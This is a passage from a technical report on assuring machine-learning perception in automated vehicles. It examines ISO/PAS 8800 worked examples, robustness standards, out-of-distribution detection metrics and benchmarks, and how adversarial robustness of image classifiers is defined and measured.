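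Each report also comes with a confidence score. If engineers accept only high scores, precision is usually high and recall low. As they lower the cut-off, the detector finds more signs but also makes more false reports. Plotting precision *p* against recall *r* gives a curve, and the average precision is the area under it:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision for each object class, and some versions also average over several overlap limits. With stop signs as the only class, it is the average precision for stop signs. Hawkins requires a value of at least 0.90 but doesn't specify the overlap limit, and a stricter limit can considerably lower the same detector's score.

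A score of 0.90 does not ensure that the detector finds 95% of the signs. Suppose two detectors are tested only on frames with a stop sign within 80 metres. The first never makes a false report but finds only 90% of the signs, however low the cut-off. The area under its precision-recall curve is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first safety requirement allows. The second finds every sign, but one in ten of its reports is false at every cut-off. Its area is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, so it also passes. A car with the first detector is more likely to drive through a stop sign, and a car with the second is more likely to brake unnecessarily.

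Hawkins is aware of the problem and writes that anyone who uses a composite score has to understand how it combines its parts. He also writes that developers must show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, which includes calculating real distances from the video images to relate box overlap to the 1.2-metre limit. He describes this check but doesn't give its result. It would be simpler to keep a separate minimum for recall alongside the composite score.

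### 1,728 combinations of conditions

The detector has to reach 0.90 in poor conditions as well. The example gives four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. One of the data requirements calls for samples of "each viable combination", so engineers may leave out those that cannot occur.

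The original data consist of about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes, or about 30 images per combination across all classes. If the classes were equal in size, each would have about 1,200 images. Even if every stop-sign image showed a different combination, more than 500 combinations would have no stop-sign image. The developers also set aside a fifth of each class for internal tests, which would be about 240 stop-sign images.

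A convincing test would need far more. Suppose engineers wanted to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector finds at least 95% of stop signs in one combination of conditions. Even if it makes no mistakes, they need 59 independent images, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For all 1,728 combinations, they would need about 102,000 images of stop signs. A team could read the requirement less strictly and test the average over all conditions, but an average could hide a combination in which the detector finds almost nothing.

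Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images. The developers found too few pictures with heavy rain, for instance, so they used simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checked a random sample of the results. Because a computer can add any weather to any photograph, the number of images is no longer the obstacle, but the evidence depends on whether the detector responds to artificial fog as it does to real fog. Also, a hundred foggy versions of one photograph are not a hundred independent tests.

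For the final check, people who did not help develop the model assemble a separate set of images. They add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations known to trouble human drivers, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The selected model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, with haze representing fog.

It is hard to say whether the detector passes, because the requirement covers fog from "none" to "high" and Hawkins does not say where a haze level of 0.5 falls in that range. He also writes that the model must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he reports no result for human drivers. If 0.5 means medium fog, the detector fails the requirement and goes back to an earlier stage of the process. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle engineers might then agree to let the system operate only up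 to a certain level of fog. That would be sensible, and a single average over all weather would not have led them to it.

None of the tests Hawkins describes deals with unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs or calibration. The haze test measures robustness to a known condition that the training data are supposed to include. No test involves searching for a patch or a small change that would make the detector miss a sign, or comparing the detector's confidence with its accuracy.

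The car is meant for British roads, so the developers removed the German images that showed signs not found in the United Kingdom. That makes sense for training, but they could easily have kept those images to test how the detector handles unfamiliar signs. Hawkins also notes that detectors of this type generalise poorly in an open world. He proposes training techniques that improve performance, but no separate test of whether they worked.

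Hawkins's example shows that a specialist in safety cases can go through the main stages of the ISO/PAS 8800 process, from vehicle requirement to test result, without out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples or calibrated uncertainty coming up. This does not establish that the standard permits a company to ignore them, because Hawkins presents a single pass through a process that he expects to be highly iterative, and he says that the example does not address every requirement.

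### Thresholds for a geofence

A second worked example comes closer to two of the properties. It is from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, who are engineers at the chip company Qualcomm. The example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI module has to recognise whether the car is inside its ODD. If the module places the car on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road alongside, the system may offer hands-off driving where it is not safe.

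The engineers derive nine requirements, several with numerical limits. The module must be at least 99% accurate in normal day and night driving and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. It must also calculate its confidence that the car is inside the ODD at least five times a second. If that confidence drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

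Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept and state these thresholds without deriving them. Some also need more definition. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one false classification in that time. The two limits might be compatible if a long run of wrong answers counts as a single false classification, but a tester would need to know whether it does.

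They also outline how to connect such numbers to harm. The company measures each quantity in tests, estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a vehicle-level target. They suggest a target of one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the company tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The vehicle would then meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event, and the company would need evidence for that figure.

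Raising the threshold might not help either. A threshold of 0.85 catches an error made with a confidence of 0.82, but an error made with a confidence of 0.99 passes both thresholds. The safety response depends on the confidence score, yet none of the nine requirements covers whether the score is calibrated. A confidence threshold only specifies what the car does with the score, though it is easy to mistake for a calibration criterion.

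### Standards for AI in general

Other committees have written AI standards that are not specific to cars. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, cites more than a dozen such documents from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), on subjects including data quality, bias and risk management. Two lines of work are directly relevant to the three properties.

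ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions across all industries. It is a technical report, so it informs developers without imposing requirements. It has subclauses on adversarial and malicious inputs, changes in the environment, choosing AI metrics and deriving acceptance criteria, and it treats the lack of a prior specification as a problem for testing. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts its general framework to road vehicles. TR 5469's committee is now preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, under the same title. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

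The ISO/IEC 24029 series treats measurement in more detail. Part 1 gives an overview of robustness in neural networks, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests. It describes how to measure both adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness.

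For unfamiliar inputs, the main measure is the drop in performance:

*D* = *P*_in − *P*_out

*P*_in is the model's performance under expected conditions and *P*_out is its performance under unexpected ones. The organisation has to set a limit in advance, and the model counts as robust if the drop in performance, *D*, is below it. Suppose one sign detector reads 95% of familiar signs and 88% of unfamiliar ones, while another reads 80% and 76%. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the first fails and the second passes, although the first is better on both kinds of sign. A carmaker would therefore also need to set a minimum for *P*_out.

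The draft also uses "out-of-distribution" differently from most machine learning researchers, mainly to mean conditions outside the domain the developers intended the system for. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany that encounters Austrian German. A rare sign on a road within the car's ODD would come under in-domain robustness, even if the training set contained nothing like it. A company that tested its detector only on foreign signs could claim to have assessed out-of-distribution robustness and still know little about how the detector handles the unfamiliar signs its customers will meet.

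For adversarial examples, the draft suggests counting how often the model misclassifies inputs that an attack has changed by no more than a fixed amount. It names standard methods for constructing the attacks but doesn't specify that amount.

Calibration does not appear. The draft does offer ways to assess uncertainty, among them the entropy of a model's output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer:

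*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the confidence the model assigns to answer *i*. The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of higher robustness, which favours overconfident models. When a detector with only two classes is shown a sign that belongs to neither, it might divide its confidence 99 to 1, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. A less confident detector might divide it 60 to 40, for 0.97 bits. By this measure the first detector is more robust, even though it would give the car a confident wrong answer. Entropy measures how confident a model is, but checking whether that confidence is justified requires comparing its predictions with the true answers.

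Throughout, the draft calls for organisations to base their thresholds on the task, the use case and good practice, and to justify them, but it does not require them to link the thresholds to a rate of harm. If a team sets no threshold during initial planning, it must define one during development, taking into account a baseline evaluation of performance. A team could therefore set the threshold at whatever its model already achieves.

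The table compares these documents and the two worked examples. Any headings it refers to are from the document's table of contents.

| Document or example | Unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial examples | Calibration | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Covered, according to *Taming Silent Failures*; no heading | No heading | No heading; one on managing uncertainty | Annex of typical metrics | Set by the company |
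| Stop-sign example, Hawkins | No test | No test | No test | Mean average precision | 0.90 |
| ODD example, Abbaspour and colleagues | Sensor errors and moderate weather only | No requirement | Uses confidence without checking it | Accuracy, loss of accuracy, errors per hour | 99%; under 1%; one in ten hours |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Heading on environmental changes | Heading | No heading | Heading on choosing metrics | Heading on deriving acceptance criteria |
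| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft, 2025) | Named | Named | Not named; entropy and similar measures | Drop in performance; misclassification rate under attack | Set by the organisation in advance |

The numbers all come from the worked examples, and none of them measures any of the three properties. A carmaker could still combine the documents. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria and a justification for the underlying requirements, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 provides measures for two of the properties. The carmaker would still have to find a measure for calibration, choose the test images and thresholds, and connect them all to the vehicle's risk.

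### The next edition of ISO 21448

The revision of ISO 21448 could add that connection, but the second edition became a working draft only in July 2026, and its text may change a good deal before publication. The scope statement ISO has released covers systems that a remote operator can influence and communication with a back office, where these can lead to safety hazards. It does not mention machine learning.

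The draft scope excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The second exclusion seems aimed at people who abuse their own car's functions, such as a driver who tricks the system that checks for hands on the wheel. A stranger who sticks a patch on a road sign isn't using the system, so it is unclear from the draft scope whether SOTIF analysts have to consider the patch. Some engineers now propose analysing hazards and threats together.

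ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, may bring safety and cybersecurity closer together. Simkin gives the title of its Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", so the annex at least puts both under one heading. ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 was still in preparation when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO is extending SOTIF to other machines. Its committee draft ISO/CD 6135, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers equipment such as excavators and bulldozers at automation levels 1 to 5. It has the same exclusions for cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse, and it also excludes machines that continue to learn after development, whose models could change after testing.

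The draft does cover existing systems that a company adapts for a different ODD, for example an automated digger that moves from a quarry to a city building site. The training data for its detector might not include a pedestrian with a pushchair. The company would have to apply the SOTIF process again, and a new hazard analysis should identify pedestrians as a concern. The company would have to test the old model on pictures from the new site to find out whether it can recognise pedestrians.

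## Inputs unlike the training data: what can be measured

A company that moves an automated digger to a new site can test how accurately its object detector works on pictures from there and how reliably a separate program, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, flags those pictures as unfamiliar. The digger can do well on one test and badly on the other, and both results depend heavily on which pictures the company uses.

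Henne, Gansloser and colleagues expect that a car with calibrated confidence scores and an OOD detector to flag unfamiliar inputs will face fewer of the unknown hazardous scenarios that SOTIF addresses. They make this prediction in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

### Inside and outside the operational design domain

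*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) represents the world as nested regions. The largest, *W*, contains everything a system could encounter. The ODD, *C*, is inside *W*, and *M*, the part of the ODD that the model represents, is inside *C*. *M* has holes, labelled *B*, where the model failed to learn what its developers wanted. The traffic sign examples in the table come from the paper.

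| Where the sign lies | Example | Would an ordinary test reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| In *W* but outside the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car built for the European market | No, because the test images come from the ODD |
| In the ODD but outside *M* | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Only if testers collect enough pictures of it |
| In a hole *B* | A sign the model did not learn, because developers chose the training settings with the best overall score | Yes, if testers score each sign separately |

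Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly, to cover both the rare sign and the unlearned sign. The unlearned sign may look just like hundreds of training images, in which case software that searches for unfamiliar inputs won't detect it. At SAE level 5 the ODD is the whole world, so no sign lies outside it, but a sign can still be rare or unlearned.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, noticed that earlier papers had no formal definition of "out-of-distribution" and proposed one. It compares a familiar distribution *P*_in with another distribution *P*_out. The latter is out-of-distribution if, for every *δ* between 0 and 1, there is a region *R* of inputs and labels where

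*P*_out(*R*) > *δ*, while *P*_in(*R*) < *ε* for every *ε* > 0

Practically all the unfamiliar data must therefore lie where familiar data never occur. Their example is a picture of a car, for a model trained on animals. The definition excludes the rare sign in the table, which occurs in the familiar data, though seldom. It applies to whole distributions, not to a single camera frame. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers only ever see a sample of the distribution, so a carmaker could not check directly whether the definition is met. In practice, testers pick a set of images and declare it unfamiliar.

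### New conditions and new classes

Hodge and colleagues also sort shifts by which probabilities change. Here *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The road authority examples are illustrations.

- In a *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. A model trained on daytime pictures meets the same signs at night.
- In a *label shift*, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x*|*y*) does not. A road authority introduces a new class of sign.
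- In a *concept shift*, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes but *p*(*x*) does not. The authority gives an existing sign a new meaning.

In a pure concept shift, the meaning of the images changes but the images stay the same, so no software that looks only at images can detect it. The carmaker has to learn the new meaning from the authority.

Under a covariate shift, the obvious thing to measure is the model's accuracy. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier got 93.7% of the original images right, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they increased the brightness in three steps. These figures don't show at what brightness the images become out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues mention that a set of images could be called out-of-distribution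 once accuracy on it falls below a limit the user has chosen. This criterion would suit a safety requirement quite well, but its result depends on the model, and it can't be used to judge a single image.

Accuracy is much less useful for new classes. A classifier with a fixed list of signs cannot name a sign that isn't on the list, so its accuracy on such signs is always zero. A company can still test whether an OOD detector flags them.

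The two measurements can conflict in fog. If a model still reads stop signs correctly, an alarm doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a "full-spectrum" test, which counts blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as familiar, and they report that all current methods struggle with it. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, count fog as unfamiliar because they want to catch any departure from the training data. An OOD detector that flagged every foggy picture would do perfectly on their fog test and badly on a full-spectrum one. A requirement for "good OOD detection" would mean little unless it specified whether a readable sign in fog counts as familiar.

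### How an OOD detector scores an image

Most OOD detectors work in the same four steps:

1. The model processes the image. One of its last layers produces a list of numbers *f*, called features, which summarise the image. The final layer turns these into one number per class, *z*₁ to *z*_C, called logits.
2. The OOD detector uses the logits or the features to calculate a score *S*. In the formulas below, a high score means "familiar".
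3. It compares the score with a threshold *λ* that developers have set in advance, often so that 95% of familiar images score above it.
4. If *S* is below *λ*, it flags the image.

The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the model's usual confidence in its top answer:

*S* = maxᵢ (e^(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*))

The energy score uses the same logits but does not divide by their total:

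*S* = log Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a familiar sign the logits 12, 4 and 3, and an unfamiliar sign the logits 5, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both signs, so both get a top probability of 99.95%. Their energy scores are about 12 and 5, and a threshold of 8 would separate them. The threshold works only if unfamiliar signs tend to produce low logits, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they do.

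A third family of scores ignores the logits and measures distance between features. One widely used version is the Mahalanobis distance:

*S* = −minₖ (*f* − *μₖ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μₖ*)

Here *μₖ* is the average feature list of class *k* in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary around those averages. The score is low if the image lies far from even the nearest class. Keser and colleagues also test a simpler measure, the cosine of the angle between *f* and the average feature list *f̄* of all training images:

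*S* = (*f* · *f̄*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*f̄*‖)

It needs only one comparison per frame, however large the training set was, which makes it practical in a moving car.

### Two meanings of the same error rate

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

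The other number, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on whether "positive" refers to familiar or unfamiliar inputs, and researchers use both conventions.

| | Unfamiliar counts as positive | Familiar counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | Zhang and colleagues; *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* | Keser and colleagues |
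| Testers set the threshold so that | The OOD detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs | The OOD detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs |
| FPR95 is then | The share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags | The share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts |
| An FPR95 of 20% means | 20% false alarms, 5% missed | 5% false alarms, 20% missed |

The AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the FPR95 can differ, so two suppliers could each quote an FPR95 of 20% for OOD detectors that behave very differently on the road. Hodge and colleagues rightly want requirements that developers can measure, and suggest the form "false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%". A contract or standard that uses this wording would also need to state which inputs count as positive.

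### 5,400 false alarms an hour

An OOD detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames raises far too many false alarms for a car's camera. At 30 frames a second, the car processes 108,000 frames an hour, and wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones produces about 5,400 false alarms.

Let *π* be the share of frames that are unfamiliar, *d* the share of those that the OOD detector flags, and *a* the share of familiar frames that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

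*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*)

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, which is about one an hour. Even if the OOD detector catches them all (*d* = 1), only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine if it also wrongly flags 5% of familiar frames. For half the alarms to be genuine, it must wrongly flag no more than about one familiar frame in 100,000. The usual measures, AUROC and FPR95, don't show whether a detector can do this. AUROC averages over thresholds that no carmaker would use, and FPR95 describes a single threshold, which may be far from the right one.

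The calculation treats each frame separately, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An unfamiliar sign usually stays in view for a second or more, so the software could wait until it has flagged several frames in a row. But successive frames are nearly identical, and software that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Five false flags in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if the mistakes were independent, when the probability would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. A company would have to measure false alarms per hour on continuous video and decide how many it can accept given what the car does after each one.

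### What the benchmarks show

Engineers tried to connect these measurements to SOTIF soon after ISO released the standard's first version. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Jens Henriksson and colleagues argued that the SOTIF process should produce a safety requirement for an OOD detector, which they call a supervisor. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and combined each with three supervisors, one of which used the maximum softmax probability. The unfamiliar images were photographs of other objects, pictures of house numbers, and random noise.

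Noise should be the easiest of these to recognise. The softmax supervisor reached an AUROC of 99.0% on noise with the DenseNet-121 classifier, but only 33.0% with VGG16. The other two supervisors scored below 6% with VGG16, which means they almost always rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. The other sources did not reveal this problem, since all three supervisors scored between 83% and 90% on them with VGG16.

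The team also measured how many images a supervisor has to reject before accuracy returns to its original level. With DenseNet-121 as the classifier and photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar images, the softmax supervisor had to reject 62% of all images, though only half were unfamiliar. This measure is closer than an AUROC to what a carmaker needs to know, because it shows how much input the system must reject to restore accuracy. The images were tiny and the classifiers are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks have also found that results depend on the choice of unfamiliar images.

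*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divided unfamiliar data into "near" sets, which contain only new classes, and "far" sets, which also differ obviously in style. For their largest tests, Zhang and colleagues could not easily draw this line by content because the familiar data, ImageNet, already covered 1,000 varied classes. They instead sorted the unfamiliar sets by how hard they were for OOD detectors to identify. A standard could not use "near" in this sense to specify a test population, because it means only "hard for current methods".

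Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. With a common classifier trained on ImageNet, maximum softmax probability reached an average AUROC of 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far sets. The energy score reached 75.9% and 89.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance only 55.4% and 74.3%. ASH, which alters the features before calculating a score, did best among the methods they applied to this already trained classifier, with 78.2% and 95.7%. But on CIFAR-10, ASH reached only 75.3% and 78.5%, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for softmax. They conclude that no method is best in every case.

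Averages also hide cases where the ranking of methods reverses from one unfamiliar set to another. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a newer method, lists results for each set. The ODIN method scores higher than softmax on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs (94.4% against 92.8%), but lower on SSB-hard, a set of classes taken from a larger version of ImageNet (77.2% against 80.4%). In one comparison, the new method ranks in the top four on four of six unfamiliar sets, which is respectable but not a clear win.

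Keser and colleagues ran a test more relevant to carmakers. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as the familiar data and added unfamiliar objects or bad weather. They applied seven existing methods to a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. Their own method takes features from a large general-purpose vision model and estimates how common similar features are in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for four of the existing methods and the best version of the new one.

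| Method | Real objects on the road | Computer-generated objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 60% | 61% | 64% | 70% |
| Energy score | 50% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68% | 49% | 57% | 42% |
| GradNorm, based on gradients | 80% | 45% | 98% | 99% |
| General-purpose vision model | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

GradNorm is almost perfect on fog and rain but worse than chance on computer-generated objects, where it ranks last among the seven existing methods. A company that tested it only in bad weather would miss this weakness. The energy score does respectably on ImageNet but no better than chance here.

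The new approach does very well throughout, though the bottom row probably overstates its performance. Keser and colleagues tried many combinations of vision model and density estimate, and this one had the best results overall. With a smaller vision model, the AUROC ranged from 82% to 95%. Even the best combination's results varied with the weather. It wrongly accepted none of the pictures with dense artificial fog, but 36% of those with light fog. It also wrongly accepted 2% or less of the pictures with artificial rain, but about 35% of those with real rain. The artificial rain pictures showed drops on the lens, while the real ones showed only the rain in the scene.

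*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test built from mistakes in ImageNet. Human annotators found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that don't belong to any of the 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had accepted them. The team paired the most accurate of its eight conventional classifiers with each of 21 OOD detectors and reported the best result for each of 15 unfamiliar sets. Familiar inputs count as positive, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the OOD detector misses. It ranged from 1.2% for photographs of plants to 65.0% for the new set. The best method varied from set to set.

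Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because a carmaker has to choose its OOD detector before it knows what the car will meet. But the new set is deliberately difficult, and many of the errors might not matter on a road. More than half of the set's images show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed of dog, and mistaking one breed for another is unlikely to change how a car drives.

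The team also tested models that compare an image with written labels. When another AI system generated the labels for possible unfamiliar classes, the models missed 58.6% of the unfamiliar images on average. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar classes, the average fell to 13.8%. Supplying names could help models detect a new road sign that the authority has already announced, but not an object nobody has thought of.

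### Why no OOD detector can catch everything

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that under some conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. This is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the same image could then come from either group. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when the two don't overlap.

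In a simplified example, developers train an OOD detector only on familiar signs. New photographs of those signs never match the training photographs exactly, so the detector has to allow some margin around the training photographs. A different sign that falls within the margin will pass. If the developers narrow the margin, the detector starts to reject familiar signs. They can't choose the right margin for every possible sign without knowing something about the signs that will appear.

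These theorems are limited evidence against OOD detectors. Fang notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and gives other conditions under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* finds that several negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform guarantee. In learning theory, such guarantees generally let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. The theorems do rule out a blanket claim that an OOD detector works on "unknown inputs", so a supplier has to specify which unknown inputs the claim covers.

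### Whether the input is new or the model is wrong

Guérin and colleagues raise a more practical objection. A car needs to detect when its model is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of that. The model may be right about an unfamiliar image, such as a slightly brightened one, and an alarm then makes the system less available for no benefit. Even a perfect OOD detector would miss the model's errors on familiar images.

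The researchers tested this by simulating perfect OOD detectors, which was easy because they knew which images they had added. They used two classifiers and 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data, including new classes, image distortions and adversarial attacks. In most of the tests with new classes, the simulated detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

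The 7% depends on the mix of images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 94% right, and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 600 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. But if only one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 frames contain about 6,000 errors on familiar inputs and one on an unfamiliar input. The perfect OOD detector would catch only that one, so it would be almost useless as a general safeguard against errors.

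An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could still be worth having. A carmaker can estimate a model's error rate on familiar inputs from an ordinary test and design the car around it, for example by adding radar, but it has no such estimate for inputs that the test didn't include. The detector addresses errors on those unfamiliar inputs, which are a smaller problem than errors on familiar ones, and a carmaker should not present it as a solution to both.

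There is some evidence that segmentation networks make more errors on less familiar road scenes. Keser and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on street scenes from India. For one network, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that their OOD detector rated most familiar. That is a useful improvement, but it required rejecting the other three-quarters of the images. At the usual threshold, the detector would have flagged almost every Indian image, so the company could use it to detect that the car had left Europe but not to identify which Indian streets the network could handle.

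Guérin and colleagues would judge any such software by how many of the model's errors it catches. They ranked six methods by errors caught and by unfamiliar images caught, and the two rankings differed, so the choice of measure affects which product a company buys. It also affects how engineers build the software. One method draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the classifier got wrong, the boxes became tighter and the method caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

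### Fixing the test population

A standard could require the company to name the unfamiliar inputs on which it tests, rather than require an OOD detector that works on everything. For a British sign detector, these could be the foreign signs that the developers in Hawkins's example removed from their German images. The company could then report how often the model is wrong about these signs, how many of the errors the OOD detector catches, and how many false alarms it raises per hour of ordinary driving. The learnability theorems do not rule out such a test, because its results apply only to the signs tested.

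Once the test population is fixed, however, developers can tune their software to it. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that in the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the unfamiliar training data also appeared in the unfamiliar test data, which unintentionally turned the test into ordinary classification. They now use separate classes for training, tuning and testing. An assessor could go further and keep the test signs secret, or replace them regularly.

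The company would also need enough test images. If an OOD detector misses a share *p* of unfamiliar inputs, the standard error of the estimate from *n* independent images is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of less than 3.9 percentage points either way for their set of 655 images. That is far smaller than the gap between the 1.2% and 65.0% obtained with different unfamiliar sets. The company should therefore put more effort into choosing the right signs than into taking more photographs of them.

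Many photographs of one sign can also make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a company has 100 photographs of each of 30 foreign signs. If these were 3,000 independent images, the margin of error would be at most 1.8 points. But if the OOD detector either recognises a sign as unfamiliar in every photograph or misses it every time, the company has tested only 30 independent cases, and the margin could be as large as 18 points.

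## Adversarial examples: what can be measured, and whose job it is

Adversarial examples exist only once someone has searched for them, usually with one particular model in mind, so a carmaker can't collect them the way it can photograph foreign signs to test its detector. Testers can search for a harmful change to an input themselves, as an attacker would, or try to prove mathematically that there isn't one. Either way, they first have to decide which changes to consider.

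### Which changes count

A classifier *h* is robust at an image *x* if its answer stays the same for every change *δ* in a stated set *S*:

*h*(*x* + *δ*) = *h*(*x*) for every *δ* in *S*

Both *x* and *δ* are lists of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. *δ* adds a positive or negative amount to each value.

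In most research, *S* is a ball, which contains every change up to a radius *ε*. Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |*δᵢ*|.
- The L2 norm combines all the changes into one distance, √(Σ *δᵢ*²).

A common L∞ radius is 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so this radius lets every value change by up to eight levels, which a person would barely notice.

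A white sticker on a red sign lies outside that ball because it changes a few values by far more than eight levels. A detector could be perfectly robust at 8/255 and still miss a stop sign with a sticker on it. A test with stickers could also miss a weakness to faint patterns spread over the whole picture. The choice of *S* determines which real attacker, if any, the test represents.

Some researchers define the set by a physical change instead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One benchmark, MetaRoom, is based on what an indoor camera sees when it moves or turns slightly. The best programs proved 93 of 100 cases, but the designers' examples of these movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees,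 and the camera in a moving car surely shakes more than that. Another benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several programs settled all 72 cases, but their proofs cover only the distortions that the generative model can produce.

An object detector needs another definition of robustness, because its output is a list of boxes and some of them may change harmlessly. One benchmark in the competition uses a small version of the YOLO detector and counts it as robust if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. The best program proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This definition would suit checking that a car doesn't miss a stop sign, but not that it doesn't brake for a vehicle that isn't there, because it allows any number of false boxes elsewhere in the picture.

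### An upper and a lower bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change in the set. If *yᵢ* is the correct label of image *xᵢ*, then

*A*(*ε*) = (number of images where *h*(*xᵢ* + *δ*) = *yᵢ* for every ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*) / (number of images)

Nobody can try every possible *δ*, so testers usually know only that *A*(*ε*) lies between two other figures:

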